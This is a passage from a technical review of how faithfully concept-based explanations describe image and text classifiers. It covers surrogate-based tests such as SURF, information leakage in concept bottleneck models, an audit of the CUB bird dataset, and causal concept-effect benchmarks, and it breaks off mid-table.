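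The ICE paper compared non-negative factorisation, PCA and clustering, using 5 to 50 concepts per class on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on 200 bird species. PCA recovered the model's outputs best, followed closely by non-negative factorisation, and clustering was worst. But PCA's concepts were the hardest for people to recognise. In a study of 157 participants, each had to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five concepts, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For ImageNet concepts from a standard network, participants were right 74.4% of the time with non-negative factorisation, 66.3% with clustering and 37.8% with PCA. The PCA group didn't seem to notice that it was doing worse, since it was no less confident than the others, at 78.3% against 77.7% for non-negative factorisation.

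Kůr and colleagues prove how these kinds of error relate. If we measure each as a root mean square over the inputs, then

error of the best surrogate ≤ error after rebuilding ≤ L × error in the rebuilt representation

The left-hand inequality holds because rebuilding the representation and applying the head is one of the allowed surrogates, so the best surrogate does at least as well. L is the largest factor by which the head can magnify a change in its input. Accurate rebuilding therefore guarantees good recovery, though recovery can also be good when rebuilding is poor. In the St Bernard example, the representation was (2, 3) and the weights were (4, 0.1). An explanation that drops grass rebuilds the representation as (2, 0), an error of 3. Since L is about 4, the inequality allows a logit error of up to about 12, but the actual error is only 0.3.

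Kůr and colleagues also distinguish recovery from completeness, which is whether the concepts' individual contributions, plus a constant, add up to the output. When the rebuilding step and the head are both linear up to a constant, this sum exactly equals the rebuilt output, so any gap between the sum and the model's original output comes from the rebuilding. Otherwise there can be further error, because concepts may interact in ways a sum cannot express.

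### The objection to powerful surrogates

A surrogate can recover the output from concepts that are useless to a reader. In the image classifier ResNet-50, for example, the representation has 2,048 entries. Almost any 2,048 directions chosen at random determine it completely, even though they are meaningless as concepts. A surrogate can therefore rebuild the representation from the concept scores without error, which gives these concepts perfect completeness.

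Kumar and Ahuja object that previous evaluations left too much of the computation to the surrogate. In their view, the surrogate stands for the mental computation that readers must do to get from the explanation to the output. If the surrogate is itself a neural network, that step remains unexplained. They set three requirements for a sound test. The surrogate should be as simple as possible. It should use every part of the explanation, including the importances, since otherwise the test would not detect wrong importances. The error measure should cover all of the model's outputs, not only the predicted or correct class.

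They argue that the evaluations from ConceptSHAP and ICE fail all three. ConceptSHAP's surrogate had about a million learned parameters in their experiment and needed 205 million arithmetic operations. Neither method's surrogate uses the concept importances.

Their alternative, SURF ("surrogate faithfulness"), multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the products:

predicted logit of class i = Σₖ αᵢₖ uᵢₖ(x)

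where uᵢₖ(x) is the score of the k-th concept for class i and αᵢₖ is its importance. The model's own constant for each class goes on top. The St Bernard logit came from a calculation of this kind. The surrogate has no parameters to train, and in the experiment it took about 200 operations.

SURF has two error metrics. The logit error is the absolute gap between the model's logits and the surrogate's, averaged over all classes. The probability error, which Kumar and Ahuja call an earth mover's distance, converts the logits to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute gaps, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the probability error is ½ (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Kumar and Ahuja report both metrics because logits have no fixed scale and averaging over many classes dilutes an error on the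 predicted class, while the probability error can miss errors on unlikely classes.

Requiring a simple surrogate conflicts with Yeh and colleagues' reason for using a flexible one. No linear sum can reproduce a model that detects whether an odd number of concepts are present, even when it is given exactly the right concepts. The better choice of surrogate depends on whether the evaluation is meant to measure the information in the concept scores or what a reader could do with them. Kumar and Ahuja avoid the conflict by working only at a classifier's final layer, where the head is a weighted sum.

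### Randomising a perfect explanation

In their supplement, Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on an explanation they knew to be perfect. The final-layer weights for a class form a vector in the space of representations. Kumar and Ahuja gave each class a single concept, with the direction of that vector as the concept's vector and its norm as the concept's importance. SURF's formula then gives the model's exact logits. They next replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, then randomised the vectors as well. The results should get worse at each step, as with the shuffled explanations of Barr and colleagues.

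They ran the check on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs into about a hundred kinds of object. Each cell below gives the share of images with the same top class, followed by the probability error:

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's evaluation | ICE's evaluation | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 |
| Random importances | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random importances and vectors | 97.6%, 0.125 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

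In ConceptSHAP's evaluation, the surrogate agreed with the model on the top class far more often with the random explanation than with the perfect one. Its logit error was higher with the random explanation, at about 168 compared with about 2, so it was matching the top class despite very inaccurate logits. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the same surrogate to match the logits instead of the probabilities, agreement stayed at about 6% in all three rows.

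This result is damning for the evaluation as run, but less so for the definition of the completeness score. The perfect explanation contains enough information for this surrogate to reproduce every logit. With 2,048 entries in the representation and only about a hundred classes, a simple linear map would almost certainly be enough, but training evidently failed to find one. The definition calls for the best possible surrogate, and a trained one can fall far short of that.

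ICE's evaluation fails only in the middle row, where the importances are random, because it doesn't take importances into account. This matters little for ICE's own explanations, because at the final layer the importances follow directly from the concept vectors and the model's weights. It matters much more for methods that estimate importances separately. The middle row also shows that top-class agreement can be misleading, since it stayed at 97.5% under SURF while the probability error rose to 0.862.

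### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF on seven methods, with five concepts per output. CDISCO finds concept vectors by a factorisation related to PCA and takes importances from slopes. MCD ("multi-dimensional concept discovery") lets a concept span several directions instead of one. HU-MCD, from Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, adds a segmentation model that cuts images along the edges of objects, which makes the concepts easier to recognise. For the same object classifier, the results were:

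| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. The ranking is informative, but a milder verdict would also fit the results, because there is no agreed threshold for faithfulness and the best four almost always recover the model's top class.

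CRAFT's probability error of 0.878 is about what one would expect from predicted logits that are in roughly the right order but much too close together. For comparison, if a model gives one class a probability of 0.9 and a surrogate spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes, the error is 0.89. CRAFT's importances measure how sensitive the output is to each concept, and ConceptSHAP's are shares of a completeness score. SURF's finding that readers would go wrong by adding these numbers up is useful, but neither method's importances were designed as weights in a sum.

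Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the errors are also large because most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class. To match all of the outputs, the surrogate must also use concepts learned only from zebra images to predict a low "zebra" logit for a salmon. SAEs instead learn one vocabulary for all classes. The SAE here had 505 concepts, equivalent to five for each of 101 classes, and used five at a time. Equal counts do not make the explanations equally simple, because one MCD concept can contain several numbers.

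SAEs also had the lowest probability error on two other object classifiers, which Kumar and Ahuja report as 0.226 for one network and 0.567 for the other. On the second network, the SAE recovered the top class for only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE. MCD was best at predicting facial attributes such as hair colour, matching 96.6% of the attribute predictions, compared with 81.9% for the SAE. When the task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph, the SAE surrogate's estimates differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The other five methods could not run on that task.

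### More concepts do not always help

Under ICE's evaluation, explanations with more concepts recovered the output better, as expected. But when Kumar and Ahuja repeated the object task with increasing numbers of concepts, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE barely improved, or got worse on at least one of the two metrics. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their curves soon flattened. Kumar and Ahuja suggest adding concepts only until the curve flattens, which is better justified than the usual practice of fixing the number in advance, at 10 for ICE or 25 for CRAFT.

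HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues had reported that HU-MCD was more faithful, based on tests that delete or insert concepts. Kumar and Ahuja consider such tests unreliable because it is unclear how to delete a concept cleanly. Readers may still prefer HU-MCD, since 41 participants in a study matched image regions to its concepts correctly 70% of the time, compared with 31% for MCD.

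Both methods' contributions can add up exactly to the model's logit, but only if they include a leftover part of the representation that belongs to no concept. In one of Grobrügge and colleagues' examples, the named concepts have a completeness of 0.66. Kumar and Ahuja set the leftover part to zero, which seems right because the user never sees it.

### What a perfect SURF score would require

The randomisation check uses the final layer's own weights, written as one concept per class, as its perfect explanation. This form suits a linear surrogate, so SURF was bound to give it a perfect score. The check shows that SURF responds to errors in the vectors and importances, but not that SURF would give a high score to a good explanation in another form, such as a short list of rules.

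The explanation is also useless for most purposes, because it attributes the output "zebra" to a direction that amounts to "whatever this model counts as a zebra". SURF cannot penalise this because it tests the vectors and importances, not the names or pictures people use to understand them. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF alongside a study of how well people understand the concepts.

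The restriction to the final layer is harder to avoid. At earlier layers, the remaining computation is not linear, so a weighted sum of concept scores could fail to recover the output even with the right concepts and importances. A more flexible surrogate would bring back the original objection. Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers for future work.

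## Whether concept scores carry only what their names say

A concept bottleneck model seems to avoid the problem of choosing a surrogate, because the function that recovers the output from the concepts is part of the model itself. Its explanations therefore look faithful by construction. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model computes its output from its concept scores and nothing else.
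2. The reader can see the scores and how the model combines them.
3. Each score carries only the information that its name conveys.
4. So the reader can see, in familiar terms, how the model reached its output.

Premise 1 holds for the standard design, and premise 2 holds if the last step is a simple weighted sum. The design does not guarantee premise 3. Because of leakage, a score named "red wing" may also carry information about the species that is unrelated to wings.

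### What a score of 0.71 can encode

Suppose a model must distinguish four bird species, A to D, with "red wing" as its only concept. A and B have red wings, and C and D don't. The model scores every photograph of A at 0.71, of B at 0.93, of C at 0.08 and of D at 0.29. If any score above 0.5 counts as "present", the concept predictions are always right. But the exact score also identifies the species, and the last step, which predicts the species from the score, can learn to use it. A reader who sees 0.71 will probably think the model is fairly confident that the wing is red, but here 0.71 indicates species A.

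The difference matters when someone corrects the model. In an intervention, a user replaces a concept score with the correct value, and the model recomputes its output. A user who sees that the bird's wing is red might raise the score from 0.71 to 1. Because 1 is closest to B's score, the model now outputs the wrong species, even though the user was right about the wing.

Ordinary training can produce concept scores that carry information beyond the named concept. A common training objective is the output error plus the concept error multiplied by a weight λ. When λ is small, distorting a concept score adds little to this total, so a distortion that improves the output can lower it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on a toy task whose answer is yes when at least one of two concepts is present. With λ = 0.01,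 the scores for the first concept looked more like the answer than like the concept.

A model can predict every concept and output correctly even when its concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they name. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that did so on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. When they replaced the predicted scores with the true concept values, one model's accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

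Weak supervision of the concepts is only one cause of leakage. Removing a large share of the concepts also increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, because the remaining scores took on the missing information. Leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when the last step was a weighted sum but the task required something more complicated. In "hard" models, training the two parts separately and rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the last step prevents this kind of leakage.

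### Two measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information. The mutual information I(a; b) is the average amount by which learning a reduces one's uncertainty about b, and it is zero when the two are independent. The entropy H(b) is the total uncertainty about b. Writing cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for its score and y for the correct output, the concept-task leakage is

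CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the bird example, identifying one of four equally common species takes 2 bits. Knowing whether the wing is red provides 1 bit, and the concept score provides both bits, so the leakage is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

Interconcept leakage is the surplus information that one score carries about another:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

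Suppose the model also has the concept "hooked bill", which is present in A and C. Wing colour then gives no information about the bill, so the second term is zero. But if the bill score also has a different value for each species, either score determines the other, so the first term and the leakage are both 1. The scores for a whole model are the average CTL over concepts and the average ICL over pairs of concepts.

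To test these measures, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the accuracy that models lose because of leakage when they are given the true concept values. Across eight datasets or versions of datasets, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.84 for CTL and between 0.41 and 0.86 for ICL. CTL did better than an older measure in all eight cases, and ICL did better in five. The older measure trains small networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' scores. Both new measures were also close to zero for hard models, as they should be, while the older one was not.

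Two later papers report values for several architectures. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces synthetic benchmarks in which the rule linking concepts to outputs is known. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) compares four models on datasets that include AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. Its f-CBM model penalizes concept-task leakage during training and replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible last step.

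| Model | Data | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck model | synthetic | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | synthetic | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck model | synthetic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck model | synthetic | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Bottleneck model with separately trained parts | AG News | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| Label-free bottleneck model | AG News | 0.212 | 0.050 |
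| CT-CBM | AG News | 0.244 | 0.059 |
| f-CBM | AG News | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The synthetic results come from one training run per model, and the two papers scale ICL differently, so comparisons are safest within each half of the table. In the lower half, the models that leak most reach about 91% accuracy, and the separately trained one reaches 86.6%. But f-CBM leaks very little and still reaches 90.6%, the same as a model without a bottleneck. For this task at least, the concepts seem to contain nearly everything the model needs.

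Moreau and colleagues also give an example of what the penalty removes. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" were highest for sports articles, as expected, but they also separated articles about food, music and technology from one another. Later in training, those three groups almost merged. The concept predictions had also improved by then, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

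A low CTL value does not establish that an explanation is faithful. The energy-based model scores near zero because it can predict the output directly from the image, so its concept scores need not carry extra information. CTL also measures one concept at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when several scores are combined.

Concept embedding models compute two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the concept's predicted probability. The reader sees the probability, but the last step uses the mixed vector, so premise 1 fails as well. Parisini and colleagues note that measuring leakage on the probabilities therefore reveals little about how interpretable these models are. They also cite an earlier experiment in which removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed such models' accuracy in identifying bird species.

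### Scores that do not match their names

Apart from leakage, a score can fail to track its concept. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study this problem in models that add a bottleneck to an existing network. The network stays fixed, and training adds only two parts, a layer that turns the network's representation into concept scores and a classifier that uses those scores. They call the scoring layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the data for the actual task. This definition is narrower than faithfulness in general because it covers only the scores, not how the classifier uses them.

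Task images rarely come with concept labels, so developers often learn the concepts from another dataset. "Striped" may look different there. A result from the theory of learning across datasets limits the damage:

error on task data ≤ error on concept data + ½d + smaller terms

Here d measures how different the two datasets are. To estimate it, one trains a classifier to tell their representations apart and computes d = 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it is right 95% of the time, d is 1.8, and the bound allows the error to rise by 0.9, which guarantees almost nothing. But d is useful for comparing datasets. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on synthetic images and above 0.85 on photographs of birds. Estimating it also requires no concept labels for the task.

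The other common approach is to have a vision-language model label the task images. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the pattern of its mistakes matters as well as their number. Write f for the network's representation of an image, c* for the true labels, c̃ for the model's labels and ĉ for the learned scores. When the scoring layer is linear apart from a matching final function, such as the one that turns logits into probabilities, training on c̃ stops where the average of (ĉ − c̃)f is zero. The scores are also optimal for the true labels only if the average of (ĉ − c*)f is zero. Subtracting one condition from the other leaves

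average of (c̃ − c*)f = 0

so the labelling errors must be unrelated to the features in the network's representation. Unsystematic errors can cancel out, but a labeller that reports a boat wherever there is water makes errors that go with the features for water, and the layer learns them.

To see the effect, Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic pictures from 36 classes, with a single object in each picture, such as a red striped square. They compared two ways of predicting the class from the concept scores, using either a classifier trained on those scores or the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes. If the scores are right, the rule should work too.

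| How the scoring layer learned its concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

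The trained classifier is nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the scores. Even random directions can support an accurate classifier. The third row supports the claim about random errors, though random flips do have a pattern. They lower the labels of concepts that are present and raise the labels of absent ones, which pulls scores towards the middle but doesn't change which side of 0.5 they should be on.

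Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking imperfect labellers by the average correlation between their errors and the representation, where lower is better. Grounding DINO ranks best of the three they tested, with 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Yet the correct rule fails almost completely on the scores learned from Grounding DINO's labels, so the correlation probably isn't enough on its own to choose a labeller. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, and a labeller that does this can still be highly accurate if most concepts are absent from most images.

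Scores can be unfaithful in this sense without leakage. If the "boat" score actually detects water, it is wrong, but a classifier that applies a fixed rule to it cannot use any extra information. Scores can also leak when they are correct. In the bird example, "red wing" was always on the correct side of 0.5, but its exact value revealed the species. Schmalwasser and colleagues found both cases in the synthetic pictures. The layer trained on true labels for the task images made no concept errors, but its trained classifier had a leakage score of 0.56. When the correct rule replaced the trained classifier, leakage was zero by definition, even for layers whose concept scores were badly wrong.

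### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Most real concept lists are incomplete, because annotating concepts is expensive and nobody knows in advance which ones a task will need. A model whose list lacks "scales", for example, cannot reliably recognise reptiles. If the scores carry only what their names convey, a model with an incomplete list must be less accurate, and studies suggest that people prefer accuracy to interpretability. So bottleneck models either are unsuitable for most real tasks or need information that their concepts don't express.

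He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They assume that each concept's representation has a part that expresses the concept, which an intervention changes, and a remainder R, which it leaves alone. Sufficiency requires the remainders to supply what the concepts lack:

I(y; R | C) ≈ I(y; X | C)

where C is the true concepts, X is the input, and the bar means "given that one already knows". Localisation requires the part that expresses a concept to carry as much information about the output, given everything else in the bottleneck, as the true concept does given the other concepts. Correcting that part should then have the effect a user expects.

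To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that penalises wrong outputs when every concept has its true value. If interventions leave R intact, the lowest possible value of this term is

H(y | C, R) = H(y | C) − I(y; R | C)

Training cannot change H(y | C), so it can lower the term only by putting more of the missing information into R. This establishes sufficiency under his assumptions. For localisation, he only hypothesises that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions and that using a corrected concept directly is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

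The experiments used CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, with 22 of its usual 112 concepts. One model had 500 unnamed numbers in its bottleneck beside the 22 concept scores. Its species accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for a model with almost no leakage, and it predicted the concepts about as well. It also became more accurate when users corrected concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models' last steps. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as for two training runs of the low-leakage model. Without the extra training term, 2.0 were the same.

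This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil interventions, but weaker evidence about explanations, because hundreds of small weights on unnamed numbers can add up to a large contribution even if none is among the top five. Much of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably comes from those numbers.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when its concepts are incomplete, with or without leakage. He seems to confuse the model's output with the correct answer. A model without leakage may be wrong about many birds because it lacks a concept, but its concept scores still account for the answer it gives. A leaky model is right more often, but its named concepts account for less of its answer. His claim that a partial explanation can still be useful is more convincing.

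Whether leaked information harms readers therefore depends on what they want to do. If they only want to correct mistakes, it does little harm as long as a correction leaves the extra information intact and the last step was trained to respond to corrections. It does harm if the correction overwrites that information, as with the score of 0.71. However, good results after interventions do not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that some concept embedding models put more information about the output into the vector that a correct intervention selects, so corrections improve the output partly for reasons unrelated to the concept's meaning.

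If the extra information is in a separate, labelled remainder, someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer can at least see that the explanation is incomplete. If it is inside a named score, they will misinterpret the score. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade. Whether the cancer has spread also affects treatment, but no concept covers it, so the model may encode signs of spread in the grade score. A doctor who checks the grade and approves the recommendation would then not know that it also depends on signs of spread.

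*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that leakage about the task can be useful if the designer controls it, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. Espinosa Zarlenga does not try to refute the concern that leakage lets a model rely on misleading correlations in its training data, which he regards as a general problem of neural networks. He is right that the problem is general, but that does not make it less serious for someone relying on the explanation.

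### Where accuracy on CUB comes from

CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, is also the standard test of bottleneck models for images. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines what results on it mean. Annotators originally recorded which attributes they saw in each photograph, but most researchers use a processed version that takes a majority vote within each species. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same concept labels, even if it shows only the bird's head. The two sets of labels agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs, so a model that reports only what is visible would score about 82% for concept accuracy on the processed labels. A much higher score suggests that the model recognises the species and infers the concepts from that.

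Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original annotations alone, without the images. The best identified 37.5% of species correctly, while bottleneck models commonly report over 70%. That figure is not a strict ceiling, because the annotations contain mistakes and a model may detect finer differences than "present" or "absent". The result also helps to explain why Espinosa Zarlenga treats the full list of 112 concepts as complete and Saralajew and colleagues do not. The processed labels identify every species perfectly because each has its own combination of concepts, but the labels for individual photographs do not.

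To find the source of the extra accuracy, the audit trained simple linear classifiers on the models' concept scores, and then on the same scores rounded to "present" or "absent":

| Model and concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From its scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding, by species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding, by photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
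| Standard bottleneck, by species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Standard bottleneck, by photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

The concept embedding model gets part of its accuracy from information outside the scores, and a classifier trained on its internal vectors recovers nearly all of it. The smaller gap for the standard model may come from differences in training. When labels are assigned by species, rounding removes almost nothing, because 112 yes-or-no values can still identify the species. The leakage measures are also limited here, because they count only the information a score adds to its label. If the label identifies the species, a score that copies it has no measured leakage, whatever part of the picture the score comes from.

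Saralajew and colleagues next limited how much of the picture each concept score could use. With a standard network, a classifier trained on the scores identified species with 72% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43% when each score depended on a patch 33 pixels wide, 32% at 17 pixels and 16% at 9 pixels. Most of the drop at 33 pixels probably reflects the loss of cues from the rest of the bird, since concept accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 90.4%. But changing the network may have had other effects, and the smallest patches are too small to show some concepts. Training the 33-pixel model on species as well as concepts raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

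Small patches also let us check where a score comes from. When labels were assigned by species, the highest-scoring patch was near the head 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but near the body only 18% of the time for concepts about the body. The model was mostly using the head, the easiest part to identify a species by, to predict the colour and pattern of other parts. When labels were assigned by photograph, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

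The audit's last test, which works on any model, blurs the part of the bird that a concept refers to and measures how much that concept's score falls. In the concept embedding model, scores that range from 0 to 1 fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when the blur covered a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores showed almost no reason for the change.

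## Whether the explanation matches the causal effect of each concept

Saralajew and colleagues' blur test changes the input and measures how the output changes. Claims about a concept's effect need the same kind of test. Someone who reads "work experience: +0.3" beside a hiring model's decision will probably assume that the applicant's score would have been about 0.3 lower without the experience. Checking this requires the same application without the experience, which is hard to produce.

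### Setting a concept instead of observing it

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the causal concept effect of a concept C on a model f as

E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

where E is the average over inputs X. The notation do(C = 1) means that someone intervenes to make the concept present in every input, without touching whatever else determines the input. Without the "do", E[f(X) | C = 1] is the average over inputs that happen to contain the concept, and these may differ from the rest in other ways.

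Goyal and colleagues showed the difference with pictures of a single coloured bar. A network learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1, probably because colour and class were strongly correlated.

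The effect for a single input x is f(x′) − f(x), where x′ is the counterfactual, the input as it would have been if the concept had a different value and all background circumstances had stayed the same. For a classifier, both kinds of effect are lists with one number per class. They measure how much the output changes, whereas the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency concern how often a change flips the output.

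### Direct and total effects in a pile of CVs

Suppose a model gives every CV a score of 0.2, plus 0.5 for a degree and 0.1 for volunteering. Half of the applicants have a degree, and 80% of them volunteer, compared with 20% of the other applicants. Volunteers score 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.7 on average, and non-volunteers score 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. An explanation based on this comparison would credit volunteering with 0.4, but adding it to a CV raises the score by only 0.1. The other 0.3 comes from degrees, which are more common among volunteers. Degrees are a confounder because they influence both volunteering and the score.

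The effect of a degree depends on what else may change. If we add a degree and hold volunteering fixed, the score rises by 0.5, which is the direct effect. But if having a degree makes people more likely to volunteer, letting volunteering change too adds 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06, for a total effect of 0.56.

The gap between direct and total effects can matter much more than this. A model that ignores gender has a direct gender effect of zero, but gender still has a total effect if it influences education. An importance of zero would then be correct for an auditor checking whether the model responds to the stated gender, but misleading for one checking whether women end up with lower scores. The total effect also depends on how gender and education are related among the applicants, not only on the model.

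### CEBaB and its edited reviews

For short texts, people can write the counterfactuals. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise and keeping everything else the same. In a typical edit, a rude waiter became friendly or was removed from the review. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, each with star ratings from five people.

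We can use the ratings to compare a concept's effect on people with its effect on a model. Changing the service from bad to good raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised the predictions of BERT, a language model fine-tuned on such reviews, by 1.42. A faithful explanation of BERT should give 1.42, even though that overstates how much diners care about service.

Abraham and colleagues scored each explanation method by its error distance, the gap between the effect it predicted and the effect they measured. They calculated this distance in three ways. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effect vectors, norm difference compares only their magnitudes, and Euclidean distance depends on both.

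Most methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, did worse than a crude baseline that picked another real review with the desired combination of opinions and treated it as the counterfactual. The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, which used the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four concepts, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP used neither.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, used language models to write the counterfactuals. With three worked examples in its prompt, ChatGPT reached an average error of 0.30, compared with 0.58 for the crude baseline and 0.52 for the best method that searched existing reviews. They also proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always rank concepts in the order of their true effects if the approximations produce, on average, the same output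 as the real intervention. That assumption would itself need to be checked.

### How LIBERTy builds its counterfactuals

A human edit is only a guess at the counterfactual, since nobody knows what the same diner would have written after a better meal. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid the guess by constructing the whole process that produces the texts. For CVs, it works like this:

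1. They write down a causal graph of the concepts, with an equation that determines each concept from its causes plus random noise.
2. They draw values for an applicant from these equations and pick two pieces of background text. One is a persona, with details such as the applicant's reasons for choosing the career, and the other is a template taken from the structure of a real personal statement.
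3. GPT-4o writes the CV from the values, persona and template, with its randomness turned off.
4. They intervene on one concept, keep all the noise as it was, and recompute every concept that depends on it.
5. GPT-4o writes a new CV from the new values and the same persona and template.
6. They run the explained model on both CVs and compare the difference in its output with the effect that the explanation predicted.

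The equation for education, for example, is 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3, with each concept coded as a number. Suppose an applicant's race and age are both coded 1 and the noise is 0.35. For a woman (gender 0), the sum is 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. For a man (gender 1), it is 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Changing the applicant's gender to male therefore also changes the degree on the CV. The equation for the applicant's quality doesn't include gender, so gender affects quality only through education and the concepts that education affects.

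### Order-faithfulness

Many methods score importance on an arbitrary scale, so it is unfair to compare their scores directly with effect sizes. Toker and colleagues therefore report order-faithfulness alongside the mean of the three error distances. Order-faithfulness is based on Gat and colleagues' proposal that an explanation should rank one change above another only if the first has the larger true effect.

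To compute it for two changes, we subtract one list of measured effects from the other, do the same with the explanation's numbers, and count the classes for which the two differences have the same sign. Here is an invented case:

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of a master's degree | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Measured effect of volunteering | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
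| Difference | −0.12 | −0.13 | +0.25 |
| Explanation's figure for a master's degree | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Explanation's figure for volunteering | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Difference | −0.08 | +0.07 | +0.01 |

The signs agree for two of the three classes, so order-faithfulness is 0.67. The explanation gets full credit for "recommended", although it estimates the effect of a master's degree as 0.05 instead of 0.30. Error distance reflects this difference. For the master's degree, the cosine distance is 0.35, the Euclidean distance 0.31 and the norm difference 0.25, for a mean of 0.30.

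### Matching beats generation

The benchmark has three datasets, whose texts average 300 to 350 words. The models predict workplace violence from interviews with nurses, diseases from forum posts about symptoms, and applicants' quality from CVs. Toker and colleagues explained five models. Three were fine-tuned on the task, and the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, were used without further training.

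They tested eight explanation methods. Five were forms of matching, which searches existing texts for the three that have the desired concept value and otherwise most resemble the original. The others were counterfactuals written by the language model Gemini, LEACE, which erases a concept from the model's representation, and ConceptSHAP. For individual texts, the averages were:

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
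|---|---|---|
| Matching by a fine-tuned model's representations | 0.34 | 0.74 |
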